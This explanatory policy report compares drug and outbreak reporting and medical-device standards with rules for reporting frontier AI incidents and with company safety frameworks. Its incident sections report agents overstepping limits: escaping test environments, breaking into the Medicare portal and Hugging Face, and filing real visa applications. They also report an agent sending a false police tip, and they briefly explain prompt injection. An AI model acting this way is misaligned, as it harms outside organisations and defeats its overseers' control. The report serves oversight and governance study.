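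National regulators send copies of these reports to VigiBase, the WHO's global database, which is run by the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. The reports are coded in a shared vocabulary such as MedDRA. VigiBase holds more than 40 million reports from over 150 countries, so analysts can find reactions too rare to notice in any one country's reports.

To find one, they compare the number of reports that link a drug to a reaction with the number they would expect if the two had nothing to do with each other:

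E = (reports naming the drug × reports naming the reaction) ÷ all reports

Suppose a database has 1,000,000 reports, of which 2,000 name the arthritis drug and 5,000 name liver failure. Liver failure appears in 0.5% of all reports, so about 10 of the arthritis drug's 2,000 reports should mention it. If 40 do, the observed number is four times the expected one. Uppsala expresses the difference as an "information component":

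IC = log₂((O + ½) ÷ (E + ½))

O is the observed number. An IC of zero means that the reports match expectations, and each extra point means that the ratio of reports to expectations roughly doubles. Here the IC is about 1.95. The added halves stop small numbers from causing false alarms. A single report where analysts expected 0.1 is ten times the expected number, but its IC is only 1.3, and its margin of error extends far below zero. Analysts look for pairs where the lower end of the margin is above zero. For the 40 liver reports, the lower end is about 1.4.

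A result like this, called a signal, is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm. Patients with arthritis may also take painkillers that damage the liver, or a news story may have prompted doctors to report more cases. Specialists therefore read the individual reports before a regulator changes the drug's label or withdraws it.

The calculation compares reports only with other reports, so it can be done without knowing how many people took the drug. Calculating a rate requires that number, which can be estimated from sales figures. If the estimate is 200,000 people, 40 reports mean at least one case per 5,000 patients, and probably more, since doctors do not report every reaction.

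### The four questions about an outbreak

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, make governments responsible for reporting outbreaks. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require a report. For other events, national officials have 48 hours to answer four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
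4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Suppose a hospital has nine patients with severe pneumonia, three of them nurses, and tests for the known causes are negative. The event is serious and unusual, so the government must report it, even though nobody knows the cause or whether the disease has crossed a border. The government then sends WHO further details as it learns them.

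WHO cannot fine a government for failing to report, but it can ask the government to confirm press reports and rumours. The government must give a first reply within 24 hours.

### Reporting rules for frontier AI

Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm to people, property or the environment. Most current legal rules cover a narrower range of events.

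| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively, after the company learns that its model was involved | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, under the EU AI Act |
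| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred, or has good reason to believe it did | A new office, DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
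| OECD common reporting framework | Any AI incident or hazard | None | None | None |

Under SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the developer must also tell the police or another public safety authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to a briefing by the law firm Freshfields. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) describes the same 24-hour rule in New York, in addition to the 72-hour report. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 with the same two deadlines, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's, though many of its duties start in 2028.

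The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines in days. Companies have had this duty since August 2025, but according to METR (2026), the AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published its incident-reporting framework in February 2025. It is a form with 29 items, such as the type of harm and the people affected, that any government can adopt. The form gives reports a shared format, as drug reports have, but the framework doesn't require anyone to submit one. The OECD uses "AI hazard" for an *event* that could plausibly lead to an incident, such as an agent's failed attempt to exploit a flaw in hospital software. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, the flaw itself would be the hazard.

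The opinion article on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website recommends a worldwide reporting deadline of about 72 hours and argues that this would match practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health emergencies. The comparison with public health is loose, since governments have 24 hours to report an outbreak once they have assessed it, while drug companies have 7 or 15 days. The article also proposes that a much wider range of events be reported, including harmful autonomous cyberattacks and behaviour outside a model's intended limits. Which events must be reported matters more than whether the deadline is three days or fifteen, because a deadline has no effect on events that companies don't have to report.

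California's reporting trigger reflects the law's focus on catastrophe. The state does not require a report each time a chatbot gives a bad answer, just as a drug regulator does not require one within 15 days for every headache. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, credits the law with creating evidence for later policy, but concludes that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

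Several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also voluntarily agreed through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how they put the agreement into practice. Such sharing can help companies fix weaknesses they have in common, but it doesn't give governments or the public a count of incidents.

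### Control incidents and near misses

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the rules, controls or security measures that define their task or keep people in charge. ("SI" is the federal government's new abbreviation for AI.) An incident can meet this definition without injuring anyone. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

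A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, while a control incident originates from the AI system. According to the National Law Review's analysis of the guidance, the two can overlap, but a control incident can also involve an unauthorised payment, an unauthorised message to an outsider, or a machine moving in a way its operator did not permit.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. In a prompt injection attack, a hidden command on a web page might trick an agent into sending out private files. The agent is then following an attacker's instruction, and the agencies do not treat that as the primary cause of a control incident.

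Some cases are real and others invented:

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal steals customer records from an AI company | No | Yes |
| A hidden command on a web page makes an agent send out private files | No | Yes |
| An agent told to complete a practice visa form submits a real one | Yes | Probably not |
| An agent under test breaks into another company's servers | Yes | Yes |
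| An agent tries to leave its test environment, but a network filter stops it | Near miss | Possibly |

In Anthropic's visa case, the practice form failed to load, so the model found the real one on a State Department website, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The model filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Nobody was hurt, so California's law would not require a report unless the model had deceived Anthropic in a dangerous way.

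The agencies' definition usefully separates two problems with different remedies. An agent that follows a criminal's hidden command needs better defences against attackers, whereas one that leaves its task unprompted may need different training or tighter limits. But a hospital that loses patient records suffers the same damage either way. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a security company's co-founder, objects to the exclusion of hijacked agents. It also notes that the guidance is written mainly for developers and testers, not for the organisations their agents break into. Companies could also disagree about which actions are "significant".

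Near misses are worth reporting because they are more common than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses. If a network filter stops an agent 30 times in a month, the agent's developer can find out why it keeps triggering the filter before the filter fails. Hoefer reports that GovAI recommends extending reporting rules to near misses and encouraging companies to report early and candidly.

A candid report, however, may contain the evidence a plaintiff needs to prove that a company knew about a danger. Aviation in the United States partly addresses this problem by letting pilots report close calls to NASA, which removes identifying details. If a pilot files the report within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an accidental violation. New York will instead exempt its incident reports from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's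 AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). This may make companies more open with the state, but outside researchers will not be able to learn from the reports unless the state publishes summaries.

The White House wants faster reporting than the voluntary guidance provides. Hoefer reports that its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, then appointed an official to design the disclosure process. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

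### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics website for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the website's server and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

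Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent got in early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States).

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident internally | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 84 |
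| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 93 |

OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. Drug companies and health ministries already have to report a suspicion first and send the details later.

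None of the American state laws would have required a report. New York's was not yet in force, and there was no death, injury or sign of catastrophe to trigger California's. Australia had no reporting law for AI incidents, though its government plans AI safety legislation. The EU Code is the most likely to have required a report, because it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If those five days began on 12 August, the report was due by 17 August. But the model was unreleased, the victim was outside Europe, and OpenAI could have argued that a leak of statistics and file names was not "serious".

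Even a report under the Code would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, and the Code sets no deadline for telling the Australian government. Ordinary cybersecurity laws would not have helped much either, because they usually require the victim to report, and Services Australia had not noticed the breach. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

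A reporting deadline doesn't shorten the time a developer takes to notice an incident. If OpenAI had followed a 72-hour rule, the news would have come out about 26 days earlier, on 15 August, but the company would still have taken up to 55 days to notice the breach. Similarly, Anthropic took 72 days to detect that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, according to TechRadar's article. To shorten detection times, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents during training and testing.

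OpenAI has since asked for such a law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. On 16 September, OpenAI also published a reporting framework along with six incidents, but not the Medicare one. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that incidents affecting outsiders go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, though OpenAI says it intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible.

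### Hugging Face

In July, several OpenAI models were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can attack computer systems. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks. They were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

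Hugging Face detected and disclosed the attack. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. This was much faster than in the Medicare case, partly because the victim had noticed.

Some experts dispute that the agents were out of control. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who argued that calling AI "rogue" mistakes a badly designed reward on an assigned task for autonomy. Most of this dispute does not matter under the October definition, because the break-in was uninstructed whatever its cause. OpenAI had told the agents to attack targets inside the test but had not told them to attack Hugging Face.

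This table assumes that OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 12 August and its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. The last three rows treat rules that did not yet exist or apply as if they had been in force:

| Rule | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Arguably, by 17 August | Probably, by 26 July |
| California | No | Probably not; by 5 August if the escape counted as dangerous deception |
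| New York | No | Probably not; by 24 July on the same condition |
| US guidance of October 2026 | Voluntary report, no deadline | Voluntary report, no deadline |
| 72-hour rule with the wider trigger | Yes, by 15 August | Yes, by 24 July |

It is also unclear whether European rules required the Hugging Face attack to be reported, because it happened during an internal test and one of the models was unreleased. The AI Office could not yet enforce the reporting duty in July.

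California's law requires a developer to report an agent's escape from its test environment only if the agent used deceptive techniques against the developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue either way on whether an escape meets this test. OpenAI's request to amend the law suggests that the company does not think it clearly covers such cases.

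On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports two claims: that OpenAI created a public nuisance and that it violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both concern how OpenAI built, tested and described its models, rather than whether it reported the incident late. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has ruled yet.

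### Why AI incident reports do not give rates

AI companies publish too little usage data for anyone to calculate incident rates, and the incidents themselves are hard to count. TechRadar's article puts the number of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October at roughly 30, but the writer's own tally is over 80. OpenAI alone told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and it has notified more than 100 organisations. These are counts of different things, since one incident can affect several organisations and some affect none outside the company.

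Use is even harder to count than incidents. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of training and test runs, but a run can last a few seconds or several days. Suppose one developer reports 80 incidents in 4 billion runs and another reports 10 in 100 million. The first has eight times as many incidents, but its rate is 2 per 100 million runs, compared with 10 for the second. If the second developer's runs are also 20 times as long, its rate per hour is lower than the first's. To make rates comparable, developers would have to agree on a unit of use, such as hours of agent activity, and publish their totals.

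The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how hard it looks for them. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review old records for incidents. A rival that spent nothing on such reviews would report fewer. The AI Incident Database, a public database that volunteers help to maintain, and the OECD's automated public monitor both rely heavily on news stories, so they miss incidents that no journalist hears about.

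Not everyone has a duty to report, either. New York's law has the same compute threshold as California's, so neither covers developers that train only smaller models, although smaller models can also run agents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a University of Toronto demonstration in which openly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. They also report that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. A business that uses one of these tools may have no legal duty to tell anyone when the tool goes wrong, and the tool's developer may never find out.

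Better reporting forms would solve part of the problem. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and its recommendations included common reporting formats and consistent terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a two-part update to its main guide on incident response, with one part for cyberattacks on AI systems and one for misuse and malfunction.

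Once reports share a format, analysts could look for signs of a problem before anyone agrees how to measure use. Suppose a pooled database had 1,000 AI incidents, of which 100 involved one company's agent and 50 involved false messages to public authorities. If false messages were as common in that agent's reports as in the whole database, about 5 of its reports would involve them. If 20 did, its developer would have good reason to investigate, even without knowing how many hours the agent had worked. But companies would still need the same rule about what to report, because the comparison would be misleading if some reported every false message and others reported only break-ins.

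## Written standards and the companies' own safety frameworks

Besides rules for reporting things that have gone wrong, medicine has written standards for designing devices and testing drugs. Frontier AI has general standards for managing risk, a detailed European code and at least a dozen company frameworks. All of these let the company decide how much risk is acceptable, as does the main standard for medical devices. But the maker of a risky device must defend that decision to an outside reviewer before selling the device, and other standards set numerical limits for the maker to test against.

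### From hazard to residual risk in ISO 14971

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Suppose a company is developing a hospital pump that feeds drugs, including a strong painkiller, into a patient's vein. It would go through these steps (the numbers are invented):

1. The company writes a plan that states which risks it will accept. It decides that serious injury from any single cause must happen in fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 treatments.
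2. It describes how nurses should use the pump and how they might foreseeably misuse it, for example by typing 100 instead of 10.
3. It identifies the hazard (an overdose), the hazardous situation (a patient connected to a pump that is running ten times too fast) and the harm (the patient stops breathing).
4. It estimates the risk. If the hazardous situation arises in 1 in 10,000 treatments and seriously injures 1 in 20 of those patients, the probability of injury is 1 in 200,000.
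5. It compares the estimate with the plan. The risk is five times the limit.
6. It reduces the risk. The standard puts safer design first, then protective features, then warnings and training. Nurses need the fast rates for other drugs, so the company can't remove them from the design. It adds software that blocks any rate above the painkiller's maximum.
7. It tests the software, which stops 95% of the errors. The residual risk, meaning the risk that remains, is 1 in 4,000,000.
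8. It checks whether the software creates new risks. A patient who has built up a tolerance to the painkiller might need more than the maximum.
9. It weighs all the residual risks together against the pump's benefits, and tells users about the significant ones.
10. It collects reports once the pump is on sale. If the error injures three patients in the first 2 million treatments, when the company expected about one in every 4 million, the estimate was probably wrong and the company has to reassess.

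The company sets the limit of 1 in 1,000,000 itself. ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not give the figures, so a competitor could choose 1 in 100,000. More specific standards do set some limits. For example, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment allows at most 10 microamperes of stray current to reach a patient in normal use through parts designed to touch the heart. An outside organisation also reviews the pump before it goes on sale. In the EU this is a "notified body", a government-approved inspection organisation, and in the United States it is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

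ISO 14971 is voluntary in both Europe and the United States. European regulators presume that a company following the European edition meets the matching parts of the law on medical devices. The FDA accepts a manufacturer's declaration that it has followed the standard. A company that uses its own method has to show that the method satisfies the law, which is usually more work.

### How Good Clinical Practice becomes binding

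Good Clinical Practice is the international guideline for trials of medicines on people. It covers consent, ethical review and the accuracy of trial data, among other things. The International Council for Harmonisation, which also developed MedDRA, adopted the current edition in January 2025. The council cannot punish a company that ignores the guideline. Instead, the regulators that belong to the council agree on a text, and each one then puts it into effect at home:

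| Region | How the guideline takes effect | What binds the company |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The medicines agency publishes it, and the Clinical Trials Regulation refers to it | The principles of good clinical practice; companies must also take "appropriate account" of the guideline |
| Japan | The health ministry has an ordinance on good clinical practice | The ordinance |
| United States | The FDA publishes it as guidance | The FDA's separate regulations on consent, ethical review and trials of new drugs |

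Suppose a company runs one trial in Lyon, Osaka and Boston, and a doctor in each city enrols healthy adults without their consent. All three doctors break the law, but a different law in each city. A smaller departure from the guideline, such as checking a hospital's records less often than recommended, may not break any American regulation, but the FDA can still reject data it does not trust.

Governments could do the same for a frontier AI standard, with one shared text and a separate law in each country to enforce it. The method works for medicines partly because the regulators who will enforce a guideline help write it. The nearest parallel in AI is the international network of government testing bodies, but its British and American members cannot make companies follow anything they agree on.

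### What ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 require

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, specifies how an organisation should manage its AI work. The organisation must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct failures. An outside auditor can certify that it meets these requirements. ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, gives guidance on adapting ISO's general risk management method to AI, and there is no certificate for it.

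Neither standard prescribes how safe a model must be. Suppose one company releases a model when its safeguards stop 90% of requests for help with a weapon, and another waits until they stop 99.9%. Both can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 if they assessed the risk and followed their own procedures. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and in 2026 it disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The auditors had certified a management system rather than Claude's behaviour, so the attacks do not necessarily mean they made a mistake.

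ISO 14971 has the same limitation, but product standards and outside reviewers make up for it for medical devices. Nobody has written an equivalent of the 10-microampere limit for frontier models.

In their review of open problems, Ziosi and colleagues explain why existing standards are hard to apply. Risk management normally starts from a product's intended use. The pump has one, but people may use a general-purpose model to write a wedding speech or to search for software flaws. A developer therefore also has to predict misuse, and the methods for doing so are immature because a model's abilities depend on the instructions, tools and other software around it. Most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically.

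Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems into three kinds:

- Scientists or engineers do not agree on the answer.
- Frontier AI practice conflicts with established risk management.
- People agree on what to do, but organisations do it badly or not at all.

Predicting misuse seems to be mostly a problem of the first kind. Using capability thresholds in place of risk estimates is an example of the second. Developers' uneven use of model cards, which are short documents on a model's purpose and limits, looks like the third. The distinction matters because a standards committee can write down a practice that engineers already accept but cannot supply the missing science. Ziosi and colleagues offer no solutions, and they caution that a topic with few listed problems may be one that researchers have barely explored.

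### The EU Code's Safety and Security chapter

The EU Code of Practice is more specific about frontier models than any ISO standard. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

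The chapter has ten commitments. A company that has signed it and wants to release a new model must:

- write a safety framework, which includes a forecast of when its models will reach the next danger tier;
- identify the risks, run tests and estimate the probability and severity of each harm;
- decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests and failures of the safeguards;
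- withhold or restrict the model if they are not, add safeguards, and assess it again;
- send the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market, with the reasons for release, the test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- update that report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable, with some exceptions;
- give independent evaluators free access to the released model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless it is similar to a model already judged safe.

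The chapter also covers who is in charge, and one way to comply is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who has no role in research or product development. A company cannot normally delay an outside evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days.

Much of this resembles ISO 14971, including the estimate of probability and severity. But the estimate can be a word such as "moderate", and the company still defines its own tiers and decides which risks are acceptable. It has to justify those choices to the AI Office but does not need the Office's approval before release.

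Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU AI Act binds all providers of general-purpose models on the European market. A company that has not signed must prove another way that it complies with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Act, the Code is an interim arrangement for the most advanced models until there is a European standard. Companies that meet that standard will be presumed to comply with the Act, as makers of medical devices are when they meet the standards for their products.

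In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta were not on the list. Meta had refused to sign, arguing that the Code would restrict innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). The list has shrunk since August 2025, when about 26 companies had signed, but all seven signatories that Euronews named are still on it.

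### The Commission's enforcement powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with €20 billion in worldwide sales, the maximum fine would be 3%, or €600 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

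The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If a company's answers are insufficient, the Commission can do its own evaluation of the model. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The Safety and Security chapter's drafters had recommended a whistleblower channel in 2025.

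In early November the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

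By early December the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

Any case would test whether the Act covers such incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree. The Act has exemptions for research, and the agents broke out during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the break-ins as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Code gives this reading some support, because its signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act.

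Even a clear legal duty would depend heavily on what companies tell the AI Office. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, organisations and researchers object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. In 2025, the Code's drafters similarly urged the Commission to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

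### The INCITS project and the Frontier Model Forum's reports

In the United States, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) has started work on a standard specifically for frontier AI, titled "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". It should cover the whole risk management process, including cyber and biological threats. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits INCITS, announced the project on 16 June in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

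The project was then at an early stage. ANSI invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to take part, and scheduled a public discussion for 29 July. The project number, INCITS 594-202x, still has an "x" where the year of publication will go.

The head of the Frontier Model Forum endorsed the project in ANSI's announcement and was due to chair the July discussion. Developers know more than anyone about how to test their models, so a committee without them would probably write an unworkable standard. They also have an interest in a standard they already meet.

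The Forum also publishes its own guidance, including technical reports in 2025 on assessing capabilities, setting thresholds, choosing safeguards and using outside assessors. Ziosi and colleagues class its work as specific and easy to update. The Forum can describe a new testing method as soon as its members agree on it, without waiting for national bodies to vote. But the reports are advice, and members can depart from them without losing a certificate or breaking a law.

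### What the company frameworks have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts how many of twelve company frameworks contain each of nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updates | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
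| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

The count shows that the companies have settled on a similar outline, but not that they have promised the same things. METR stresses that some of the policies differ substantially. A framework with a vague threshold counts as much as one with a precise threshold. The figures are from December 2025 and use version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. METR proposed the idea of such frameworks in 2023, so it has some stake in their success.

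*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Oxford University, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards, including ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO 14971. It gives no scores.

They found the frameworks better than the general risk standards in some respects. Several companies have channels for reporting serious incidents, which the standards do not explicitly cover. Some also commit to testing by outsiders, which is rare in the standards. The frameworks name particular dangers and the abilities that trigger a response, while the standards are often abstract. ISO also reviews its standards only every five years.

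The frameworks were weaker on the reasoning behind these triggers. Companies often did not define risk, explain why they set a threshold where they did, or connect a test result to the likelihood and severity of harm. In the pump example, the company would be skipping from step 3 to step 6. It would know an overdose was possible and would add the software, but without a risk estimate it could not tell whether the software was enough. The standards also emphasise giving the people who manage risk enough staff and money, but most frameworks did not make clear whether they would have them.

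The main instruments compare as follows:

| | ISO 14971 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU Code | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what risk is acceptable | Manufacturer, within the law | The organisation | Company, with reasons for the AI Office | Company |
| Estimate of likelihood and severity | Required | Required where applicable | Required, in words or numbers | Usually a capability threshold instead |
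| Outside check | Regulator or notified body, for riskier devices | Auditor, if the company wants a certificate | AI Office can investigate | Varies by company |

### Scoring the frameworks against 65 criteria

The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. For each of the 780 scores, it gives quotations from the framework, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. The criteria come from Campos and colleagues' proposal for pairing risk and control indicators, which draws on aviation, nuclear power and banking.

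Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion. Suppose there were two equally weighted criteria, and one company scored 80% and 0% while another scored 0% and 60%. Their totals would be 40% and 30%, but the ceiling would be 70%. For the real frameworks it was 51%:

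| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies also have the least excuse, because other industries have long known how to appoint a risk officer or run an internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. METR's table nevertheless lists all twelve as having "accountability", because METR recorded whether a framework mentioned any such arrangement, while Stelling and colleagues looked for particular ones.

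Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. The frameworks often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. If a pump maker wrote only that overdoses must be "acceptably rare", its engineers would have no limit to compare the estimate of 1 in 200,000 with. Some companies also measure their risk relative to competitors. If each allows itself whatever its riskiest rival has already done, they can all become less safe without breaking their own policies.

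Most AI companies scored near zero on finding previously unknown risks, because they test mainly for dangers already on their lists. Drug companies cannot foresee every side effect either, such as the heart inflammation linked to Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine. But they have to collect reports of any suspected reaction, including those nobody predicted. Open-ended testing would similarly help AI companies find risks they had not foreseen.

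### What developers could object

A developer could reasonably object that Siméon Campos of SaferAI is both the lead author of the proposal behind the criteria and a co-author of the assessment. He also worked on the Oxford comparison, so the two studies are not fully independent. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involved subjective judgement, but the evidence for each of the 780 judgements is public, so a company can dispute any of them.

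The overall ceiling of 51% also depends on weighting the four parts equally. If risk analysis counted for half the total and the other three parts shared the rest equally, the ceiling would fall to about 43%. Giving governance the most weight would raise the ceiling.

Stelling and colleagues also scored companies' documents rather than their conduct. A company might search hard for unknown risks without promising to, or promise to and then do very little. A score of 18% is therefore better evidence of how little an outsider could hold a company to than of how safe the company is. Some companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have changed their published policies since then.

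Some of the low scores reflect differences in which harms the frameworks cover. Cohere's framework concentrates on harms such as malicious software and unlawful discrimination, as METR notes, so it was bound to score badly on criteria about catastrophes. This is a fair defence for a company whose models are well behind the leaders, but a weaker one for a company that competes with them.

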